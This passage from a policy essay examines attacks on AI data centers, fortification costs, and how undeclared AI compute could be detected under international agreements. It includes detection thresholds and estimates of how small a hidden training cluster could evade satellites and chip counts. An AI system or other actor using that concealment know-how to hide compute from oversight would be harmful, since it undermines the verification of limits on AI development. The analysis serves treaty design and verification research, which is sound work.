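The April strike came a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened American technology companies, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. The July dates come from a conflict monitor cited by ICT Business. W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guard claimed in July to have "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain, but that AWS did not confirm this on its status page. Independent satellite images showed damage at both sites, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes,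 Satellite Images Show*. But the images had a fairly low resolution, and pictures of a roof can't show how many of the computers underneath still work.

Ukraine's October attacks hit three data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, within four days. Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026) reports lasting disruption to banking, online shopping and ride-hailing, as well as postponed sessions at some courts. The Kaluga site has a capacity of 63 MW (Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*), about a twentieth that of Colossus 2. Russia had recently struck Ukrainian data centers, and on 19 October a Russian ballistic missile destroyed another, belonging to the telecommunications company Datagroup (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026)).

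Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, said all its systems were working normally after drones hit its Balakovo site. This was probably because there was little there to disrupt. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the site as still under construction, and Russian state media had reported that its supercomputer would start work in 2027. Some commentators instead concluded that Sberbank had protected its data centers better than Yandex had, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters article.

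Reuters said the October attacks appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions, which would make them the closest case so far to the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. But Ukraine said it was responding to attacks on its own data sites. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the attacks to have little effect on the global AI race because Russia was already far behind.

### Plans in the UAE

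In September 2026 several websites reported that the UAE was redesigning its AI data centers with blast-resistant concrete and some underground construction. These reports go back to a Reuters article of 11 September, which The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) carried. It concerns a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati AI company G42. Reuters spoke to six people, all anonymous, and the more specific claims rest on fewer of them:

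| Reported change | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| Spreading the project across the country | 4 |
| Building some of it underground | apparently the same 4 |
| Adding interceptors and jamming equipment | 3 |
| Putting the most sensitive data inside mountains | 2 |
| Using blast-resistant concrete and adding backup power and cooling | 1 |

Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. G42 replied that work was going ahead as planned and that the company continuously reviewed the details. The article is good evidence that officials were considering these measures, but it doesn't show that anyone had started building them.

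The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion. Two of the sources expected it to continue at its present site with some extra protection against air attack, while the rest of the project would probably go elsewhere. The first phase would then be hardened in place. Spreading out the rest is closer to relocation, which the Interim Agreement did not allow for silos.

Keeping the location quiet had not protected the campus. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that they said showed the construction site. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the project was near Al Dhafra Air Base, a location that had not been public. If the UAE had formally declared the site, Iran would have learned very little.

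### Who has to protect a data center

Most owners guard against intruders and bombs on the ground. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), security consultant John Bekisz listed blast-proof windows, reinforced doors, fences and vehicle barriers as defenses. He said missile attacks had "not been the top priority". He expected governments to introduce minimum security standards and audits.

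Russia has gone further, with a decree signed by Vladimir Putin in August that allows the state to take over the administration of poorly protected facilities. After the October attacks, the digital ministry said it was discussing with the military how to protect data centers.

The law of war also requires states to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians and civilian property under their control. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the questions of whether this duty includes extra physical protection for data centers and whether the state or the company should provide it. If the duty does include such protection, an international ban on fortifying data centers could conflict with existing law, while a rule that permits hardening would not.

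### Underground sites, built and proposed

Companies have put data centers in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves in the United States, China and Europe, according to The Straits Times. One recently opened in a working mine in the Dolomites, according to ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026). But Jones found that few data center companies were building underground.

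The small buried units for the American military are still a proposal. Traysar, which develops underground infrastructure, has presented a truck-mounted drilling platform called Terminus. Traysar plans to explore burying modular data centers made by Armada and linking them so that important work never depends on a single site. The US Navy has used Armada's equipment in an exercise, but that does not show that the buried version works.

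Armada's largest module is 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Matching Colossus 2 would take well over a hundred modules. A few could run a trained model for a military headquarters, but hiding a large training cluster in such modules would be very awkward.

### What a stronger building can protect

An owner can put walls around a computer hall, strengthen its roof or build it underground. The chillers and cooling towers are much harder to protect, because they would stop working inside a sealed concrete box. The owner can surround them with walls that are open at the top, space them out or install spares, but some equipment will remain exposed.

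A buried site could try to store its heat during an attack instead of releasing it. A tank holding 10,000 cubic meters of water, about four Olympic swimming pools, would absorb the heat from a 1,000 MW site for only 14 minutes if the water were allowed to warm by 20°C. The same tank would last a 10 MW site for 23 hours. A small military site could therefore close its vents and keep working through a raid, but a large AI data center could not.

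Power is also difficult to protect. An attacker can hit the substation or the power lines outside the fence. Backup generators can go underground, but they need air and an outlet for exhaust. The Balakovo data center takes its electricity from a nearby nuclear power plant, and concrete around the computers would not keep them running if that connection failed and the backup ran out.

Protecting only the computer hall is still worthwhile. A site that loses its chillers has to shut down, but the chips and data can survive, and the owner can restart after replacing the chillers. A fire among the racks does permanent damage. The three Yandex supercomputers run on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace because of sanctions. A site with a protected hall and exposed cooling would be hard to destroy but fairly easy to interrupt, which might suit a government that wants to be able to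 enforce limits on AI.

Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to store copies in different regions. Ukraine keeps critical data in allied European countries, while Russia requires companies to store data at home, which Fortune reports made the October attacks worse for Russia. However, copies do not replace lost computing power, which AI developers need in large amounts.

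The public evidence does not show how much a stronger building would have helped at any of the sites attacked in 2026. To judge that, an engineer would want to know where each weapon landed, how large it was and what failed first. AWS listed structural damage, power loss and water damage without saying how much each contributed. Neither Yandex nor Sberbank said whether its supercomputers were damaged. Companies have commercial reasons to reveal little after an attack, and governments at war have reasons to exaggerate what they hit.

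### What protection costs

The lowest estimate comes from Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels and so benefits if customers think hardening is affordable. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, reports the company's estimate that features such as perimeter walls and server protection could add about 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a data center. It is unclear whether the percentage applies to the building alone or includes the computers. Applied to the full $30 billion for the first phase in Abu Dhabi, it would add $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion.

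Larry Hall, whose Kansas company sells bunker space, told Jones that a new underground data center in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as one above ground. An average-sized building would cost about $200 million before energy, cooling and servers. The cheapest facility his company had priced was an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker for $45 million, or about $830 per square foot.

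Putting ten average-sized buildings underground would cost an extra $1 billion by Hall's figures, or about 3 percent of the price of the Abu Dhabi first phase. That estimate leaves out cooling, which is probably the hardest part. Hall also has an interest in making bunkers sound practical, and most of his clients want something smaller than an average data center.

Delay may matter more than construction cost. Hall estimates that an underground site takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. Hendrycks and colleagues expected a longer delay, three- to fivefold, perhaps because they had much larger sites in mind. Neither estimate comes from a detailed engineering study. Kantarcioglu gave no figures but thought that adding protection to existing cloud data centers would also take significant time and effort.

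### Strengthening an old site or building a new one

Most of these measures are easy to classify. Blast panels, stronger doors, walls and jamming equipment count as hardening in place because they protect a site without adding computing power. A newly dug data center counts as new capacity, and so does an old mine or bunker when an owner first installs chips there.

Backup cooling and power are more difficult because, as with widening a silo, installing them could add either protection or capacity. Suppose a site needs 100 chillers and its owner installs 140, so that it can lose 40 in an attack and keep running. With enough electricity, the owner could later use all 140 to cool 40 percent more chips.

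## Whether undeclared data centers can be found

A duty to declare data centers gives other governments a list of sites to check, but it achieves little if a government can leave a site off the list unnoticed. SALT I worked without a list because each side could count the other's silos by satellite. A data center is much easier to mistake for something else.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, looked at eight proposals for international AI agreements and asked at what point each kind of enforcement would stop working. They divided enforcement into three tasks: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, ensuring new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody monitors. They considered how well each task could still be done as the sites that matter got smaller, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power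 that a dangerous system needs. They relied on published studies, equipment specifications and building statistics, and ran no experiments.

They concluded that as sites get smaller, the search for hidden ones would fail before the monitoring of known chips. Inspectors can keep watching a chip they know about, however small the group it belongs to. But a smaller site employs fewer people, uses less power and needs less outdoor equipment, so it leaves fewer traces.

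### How small a site satellites can find

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. In the sharpest commercial images, where each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less, analysts can count the fans on each cooling unit and use the count to estimate the site's power.

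Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A 10 MW site fits into about 2,000 square meters but usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so an array of towers next to a small building stands out. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

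The 10 MW figure depends heavily on one small test. Koopmanschap and Barten report the results of a program for recognizing data centers that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

This measurement locates the limit only roughly. The sample had no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Four sites are also very few, since a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. And a detection rate doesn't measure false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads.

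Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that a more determined search might find smaller sites. Some large data centers can also be harder to identify. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data center can house tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. It expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

Epoch AI's database is the best evidence of what outsiders can find with commercial images and public records. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, it covered about 15 percent of the world's AI chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent of global AI computing power, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI mostly looks for the largest sites and started with the United States.

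But Epoch AI usually begins its searches with a tip. For example, after a newspaper reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, researchers searched one county there for buildings that looked like an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. Satellites are good at confirming and measuring a site once somebody has narrowed down the area. A government looking for a secret site might have to search a whole country without an announcement or news story to start from.

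### What a 10 MW site could do in three days

Whether a 10 MW limit is good enough depends on what an undeclared site just below it could do. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that a training run gets 40 percent of that. For 10,000 chips:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

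10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days

One draft agreement, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A site at the edge of what satellites can reliably find could therefore break that limit in about three days. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set the limit at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷, which makes a big difference:

| Size of site | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
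|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 289 days |

Satellites could probably find any unconcealed site large enough to matter if the limit were 10²⁷ operations. At a limit of 10²⁴, even a site of 1,000 chips could break the rule within a month, and the classifier missed every site of about that size. The draft with the lowest limit therefore proposes monitoring groups of chips as small as 16 H100s, which would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

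The calculation is rough and in some ways understates the problem. According to Epoch AI, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast. That would cut three days to one and a half. Chips also keep improving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If this continued, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 41,000 in three years on the same power, so a detection limit fixed at 10 MW would let a site hide more computing power each year.

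The drafters chose 10²⁴ operations as the threshold. Passing it does not automatically produce a dangerous system, and whether it is the right threshold is a separate question.

### Why construction is easier to see than operation

Building a data center visibly changes the site for months, as crews clear land, pour foundations, put up walls and roofs, and install cooling equipment and a substation. Epoch AI can often follow these stages in free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, which are too coarse to show individual cooling fans but are taken frequently. Once the roof is on and the equipment is in place, the site looks much the same from day to day, whatever the chips are doing.

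Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, a page about an 82 MW site in Virginia, shows the difference between seeing construction and inferring operation. At one building, analysts could see directly that crews had cleared the land and begun construction. They judged that another was already running because its cooling tower fans had colored smears in the images. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves a colored blur. Identifying that blur requires a very sharp picture and some interpretation, while a picture of bare earth is enough to show that land has been cleared.

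Thermal images can help because a working data center gives off heat day and night. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a large bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, in which each pixel covers 3.5 meters. The company says the image shows near-real-time activity in the cooling systems and substations. The demonstration is promising, but SatVu sells such images. The image shows that a satellite can check on a site whose location is already known, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

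Other governments need to find an undeclared data center before it starts operating. Colossus 2 took about eight months to go from cleared land to its first 239 MW, so weekly satellite photographs would have given analysts more than thirty chances to notice the construction. A satellite on the same schedule might not photograph the site at all during a three-day training run, and even if it did, a picture of the roof wouldn't show that a run was under way.

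This advantage disappears if the construction happened before the agreement. Analysts can search archived images, but they may have to cover many years. The advantage also shrinks when an owner puts chips into an existing building. The Interim Agreement was easier to verify because nobody could convert an ordinary building into a missile silo.

### Underground and underwater sites

Building an underground data center requires a large hole, a place to put the excavated soil or rock, and months of traffic. Satellites can photograph all of these, but building mines, tunnels and underground car parks requires them too. Scher and Thiergart note that governments can already detect underground construction from physical effects such as ground vibrations. These methods alone may not distinguish a data center from another kind of underground space.

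Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that the sensors have to be near the suspected site, which makes them useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country. They can be very valuable for confirmation because they pick up activity that no camera can see. Those that detect vibration might pick up the pumps and compressors that cool an underground data center.

Neither *How to Catch a GPU* nor *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a measured detection rate for buried data centers. A large one would probably still need some cooling equipment at the surface. Deeper or stronger construction also means more digging, so a government that hardened a hidden site would create more evidence while building it.

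Teague and colleagues examined whether a large AI system could be trained on the seabed. Microsoft ran a small seabed data center off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020, with 864 servers in a steel capsule that drew 240 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 megawatts, more than 600 times as much, and perhaps 75 to 100 larger capsules.

Seawater makes cooling easy, but repairs would be very difficult. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If chips failed at the same rate in a cluster of 100,000, training would stop about every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by cleaning or reconnecting a cable, which they can't do inside a sealed capsule.

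Teague and colleagues calculated how well different sensors would detect such a cluster once it was running. In most open coastal water, the heat would disperse before it warmed the surface enough for a satellite to detect. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away, but microphones that close would generally be inside the country's territorial waters, and wind farms and ships hum at similar frequencies. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the one for loudness could be off by 15 decibels either way, a factor of about 30 in sound power.

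Construction would again be much easier to notice. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which suggests that few places could make the capsules in quantity. About 60 ships worldwide lay underwater cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables such a site needs. Analysts can track these ships and watch the shipyards. Frequent repairs would keep bringing ships back to the same place.

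Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would probably find it easier to use an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building than an underwater site. They judge that both would be somewhat easier to detect once running, but much easier to build without attracting attention. They analyzed the underwater option in detail and the other two only briefly, so their work is better evidence that underwater sites are a minor worry than that either alternative would escape detection.

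### Counting chips

Another way to look for hidden sites is to compare the number of AI chips in the world with the number that known owners have. Chips are easier to account for than buildings because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from an estimate of 20.2 million chips produced worldwide, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. That leaves 4.5 million:

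| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 million |
| Other owners, some known and some not | 3.36 million |

They think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25 percent of the world total. That share is almost certainly measured in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, which implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips could be quite different.

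A limit of a million H100-equivalents is very loose, since it would allow a hidden cluster two-thirds the size of Colossus 2. To rule out a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents by counting alone, the count would have to be accurate to within 0.05 percent. Present estimates are far less accurate. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, they come from company disclosures and analysts' estimates of sales. The estimate for Google's own chips alone runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a difference of 1.4 million, or 140 times the size of such a site.

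Tracing a chip to its owner also does not show where the chip is. A company could honestly report owning a million chips and still have some of them at a site its government has not declared.

Smuggling shows how many chips can go untracked. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. This implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, well above the 1.12 million in the table. The two totals may cover different dates, or some of the smuggled chips may be in the "other" row.

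Investigators find some of this trade by comparing records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, used Chinese government records to identify purchases of at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips by Chinese universities and research institutes. Investigators can therefore find even very small transactions if they were recorded, although the worldwide total is uncertain by millions.

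Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onward and relying less on searches for secret buildings. One reason is that, as training across scattered sites improves, a search limited to very large data centers could miss a group of smaller ones with the same combined computing power. They mention 5,000 chips as a worrying size for one of these smaller sites, which would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. They still want governments to watch data center construction.

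If governments tracked every new chip, an undeclared site could only use chips made before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden sites would then mostly be a problem early in an agreement. The existing chips would matter less over time as they wore out and newer ones outperformed them. But the existing stock is already large, at 20 million H100-equivalents, and it keeps growing while no agreement is in force.

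### Power records, suppliers and people

A data center that trains AI systems draws a lot of power around the clock, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night, so electricity records can help narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run day and night, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines that together can draw 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. A steady 10 MW load is a reason to inspect a site more closely, but it doesn't show what the site is used for. The records also belong to utilities in the country under suspicion, so other governments would need its cooperation or have to obtain them by spying.

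Money and equipment leave traces too. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 10 MW site costs about $380 million, including the chips. A government can easily afford that, but it still has to buy transformers, generators and cooling equipment from suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that suppliers' public statements and private documents could reveal hidden sites.

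Baker and colleagues reviewed more than twenty ways of checking an AI agreement and interviewed 18 experts. They class supplier data, satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplementary, because a determined government could evade each one. They put more weight on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies, each of which could in principle uncover any kind of violation. Evading one method can also expose a government to another. For example, a site that is hard to see from orbit probably takes more people to build, any of whom might report it.

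Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta credited 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centers. If each of 300 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one of them reported it. With 30 people, the chance would be 26 percent.

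The 1 percent figure is invented, and the real chance could be much lower because a government would choose people it trusted and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programs would work. They also expect AI to do more of the engineering, so fewer people would know about a project. But people would still have to construct the building and install the chips.

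Inspectors can determine what satellites cannot, but they first need to know where to go. They also need permission, and Scher and Thiergart warn that governments may refuse them access to data centers that run classified networks. Most data centers would have few or no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power went to work other than AI, though the share has probably fallen since.

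Undeclared capacity could also be inside a declared site. Baker and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programs. Its inspectors compare a plant with its design documents, partly during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a site's actual power use with the amount its declared chips should need. This works less well when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary servers, because the expected figure becomes uncertain. Inspectors would have the best chance of spotting a hidden room before builders close up the walls, which is another reason to require a declaration before construction starts.

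Scher and Thiergart rate several of these methods, including satellite surveillance and human sources, as highly feasible within a year. They describe their ratings as quick, low-confidence estimates that assume governments want an agreement very badly. Such a rating means that governments know how to use the method, but it doesn't predict how often the method would find a hidden site.

### Deliberate concealment and secret capabilities

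None of the published tests measured how well anyone can find a data center that a government is trying to hide. The 100 percent detection rate above 10 MW came from sites whose owners presumably weren't trying to hide them, so it doesn't apply to a secret program.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could fully rule out deliberately hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They call the whole subject under-investigated. *Additional research for Plan A*, which accompanies a policy scenario from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, calls its own model of covert AI projects a "current best guess" and says that many on the team had different intuitions.

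Saying that undeclared data centers "cannot be ruled out" doesn't mean that they exist or that a government could count on keeping one secret. A government considering a violation would have to worry about every satellite, supplier and employee for as long as the site existed. If five detection methods each had an independent 20 percent chance of exposing the site, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 67 percent. The methods are not fully independent, and nobody knows the real percentages, but a government may be reluctant to take the risk even if each method is unreliable.

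All of these estimates come from people without access to classified information, and intelligence agencies may do considerably better. Sharper or more frequent satellite images would help most in spotting construction. They would probably help less with a small finished site, because even a photograph from a low-flying aircraft shows only the outside of the building. An intercepted message or a well-placed source could help more, since either can expose a site of any size. A major power's detection limit might therefore be well below 10 MW, or there might be no single limit.

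The nuclear precedent suggests that national intelligence agencies would matter a great deal in finding undeclared data centers. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from such agencies rather than through its own work. But a government that finds a hidden data center this way may not want to explain how it knows. The Standing Consultative Commission's privacy eased this problem for silos, but only two countries took part.

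Countries without strong intelligence agencies would depend on those that have them. Baker and colleagues suggest that such a country could trust the United States and China to watch each other, since each has every reason to catch the other cheating. That would not help if both were cheating, or if one found a violation and kept quiet about it.

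## How a hardening and declaration rule for data centers could be written

Searches for undeclared data centers are unreliable, so the most detailed draft of an AI treaty makes governments report what they have.

### What the existing drafts contain

That draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforces the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run.

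Article V would require any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that the government has declared to a new international technical body. Governments would have 120 days to find these chips, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any chips, they would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

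Large sites could stay where they are, under private ownership. Scher and colleagues would let data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents become monitored facilities after a refit, while groups of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into bigger ones. They don't specify what happens to sites in between. They want chips in fewer places because such sites are easier to watch and to disable. As a last resort, Article XII would allow governments to use sabotage, seizure or military force against hardware that someone is using to develop superintelligence, and thick walls would make that harder.

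Article X resembles the SALT rules on verification. Each government would use its own national technical means, would not interfere with anyone else's, and would not use deliberate concealment. But Article X omits the *Interim Agreement*'s exemption for current construction practices, which leaves open whether an ordinary roof could count as deliberate concealment, though presumably nobody intends that.

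Governments could also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site they suspect. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours, and until then officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. However, each inspection would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-member council that approves inspections by majority vote. That rule would catch more violations if the great powers accepted it, but they seem unlikely to do so.

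Scher and colleagues cite several arms treaties as precedents for declarations and inspections:

| Treaty | What they cite it for |
|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Inventories of large warships and notice of replacements |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty (1972) | No interference with national technical means |
| INF Treaty (1987), on intermediate-range missiles | Monitoring the gates of former missile factories |
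| START I (1991), on long-range nuclear weapons | Exchange of site coordinates and diagrams |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Challenge inspections and declared production sites |

They do not use SALT I as a precedent for letting owners modernize what they already have.

Nuclear inspectors use design checks to look for hidden rooms, and Baker and colleagues borrow the practice. These checks would matter more at a hardened site, where thick walls and new basements offer more places to hide a few racks.

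None of these drafts appears to contain a clause on hardening. Published proposals that do mention it lean toward a ban. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify data centers. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, raise an international ban on data centers in bunkers or submarines, but only as a research question. No published proposal seems to let owners strengthen existing sites while requiring governments to declare new ones.

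There also appears to be no agreement in force between states that limits data centers or requires governments to declare them, though two governments could have a private arrangement. Scher and colleagues described international discussions of AI governance as still "nascent" in late 2025, and said that the political will for their own draft agreement did not exist. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft replies that many policies lack support until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly produces it. That is true, but other policies lack support and never gain it.

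### An illustrative rule

The six clauses below are an original illustration that no government or research group has proposed. They combine parts of SALT I with parts of the MIRI draft, and their numbers are placeholders.

1. Each state gives the others a list of every data center on its territory with more than 10 MW of IT power. The list gives each site's location, boundary, IT power, number and type of AI chips, and total computing power in H100-equivalents. These figures are the site's baseline.
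2. An owner may strengthen a listed site against attack in any way that keeps its IT power and computing power at or below the baseline.
3. An owner may finish a site that is under construction on the day of signature, up to the capacity that the state has listed for it.
4. A state gives 180 days' notice before anyone starts a new site, expands a site above its baseline or builds computing space underground. Putting chips into an existing building counts as a new site. Inspectors may compare the building with its design before the walls close.
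5. Nobody may cover outdoor cooling equipment, generators or substations in a way that stops other states from counting them, unless the owner provides the same information by a route that the commission in clause 6 has accepted.
6. A standing commission handles questions in private. A state has five days to answer a question, and the commission can arrange a visit.

The baseline in clause 1 fixes a weakness of SALT I, which left American analysts to compare their own estimates of a silo's old and new sizes. The 10 MW threshold is roughly the smallest capacity that satellites can check. It is far too high to enforce a limit on training at 10²⁴ operations, so this rule could not replace such a limit.

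An owner could also avoid the threshold by splitting a large project into sites of 9 MW each, so the rule would need to count linked sites as one. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treats chips as a single cluster if the connections between their host machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on the same task. The first test would cover many buildings that do unrelated work, because 25 gigabits per second is not fast by data center standards. The second test is more relevant but harder to check.

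The phrase "on its territory" would probably cause an argument too. Amazon's data centers in Bahrain would appear on Bahrain's list, but a rival might want to count them as American because an American company owns them. The Soviet Union made a similar argument in 1972 about the missile submarines of America's NATO allies. It declared that if the allies built more than they already had or had begun, it could add a corresponding number of its own. The United States rejected this, and the *Interim Agreement* records both positions as unilateral statements. A dispute over ownership would matter less under a rule that only requires declarations, because the rule would not limit any country's total.

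Clause 3 uses a single date to avoid the five-week gap between the two dates in SALT I. It still needs a definition of "under construction", which the 1972 text lacked. If cleared land were enough, a government could clear fifty sites in the week before the signing. Poured foundations and a signed contract for a power connection would be a better test, although a determined government could prepare those early too.

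The 180 days in clause 4 would give other governments useful time to ask questions before a data center starts operating. The first part of Colossus 2 took eight months to build, so they would have had about fourteen months in that case.

### A 100-megawatt site

Suppose a listed site has 100 MW of IT power and 100,000 H100s. The owner builds blast walls around the chillers and adds a second concrete roof over the computer halls. Later, the owner replaces all the chips with ones that do three times as much computing for the same power.

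| | Outside dimensions | IT power | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | Baseline | 100 MW | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| After the walls and roof | Larger | 100 MW | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| After the new chips | No further change | 100 MW | 300,000 H100-equivalents |

A limit on dimensions, like the 10–15 percent in SALT I, could forbid the walls even though they add no computing power, and would allow the chips even though they triple it. Measuring only the inside of the building would avoid forbidding the walls but would still allow the chips.

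The rule therefore has to limit the power the site draws or the chips it holds. A power limit is useful because it keeps an owner who installs better chips from also adding more of them. But this refit would have complied with such a limit, since the site still draws 100 MW. If computing power per watt keeps growing 1.6-fold each year, a site with a fixed power supply could triple its computing power in about 2.3 years and increase it about tenfold in five years, the length of the Interim Agreement.

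A simple count of chips can be even more misleading. Suppose a site replaces 100,000 chips with new ones that each draw three times as much power and do nine times as much computing. If the site's total power stays the same, the number of chips falls by two-thirds, to 33,333, while its computing power triples. The count has to weight each chip by its performance, which is why clause 2 uses H100-equivalents as well as megawatts.

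Under the illustrative rule, the owner could build the walls without asking anyone, but the state would have to give 180 days' notice of the new chips. A stricter rule could freeze the site at 100,000 H100-equivalents. The owner could then install only a third as many of the new chips, which would draw about 33 MW and leave 67 MW of power and cooling idle. Because the owner could quickly break the limit by filling the empty space, inspectors would have to seal the spare power connections or watch the loading dock.

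A site could become more capable even if its hardware were completely frozen. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability to about a third each year. At that rate, after one year the 100,000 H100-equivalents could do what previously took 300,000. This is one reason their draft also restricts AI research, a far more intrusive rule than anything in SALT I.

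### What has to happen inside the building

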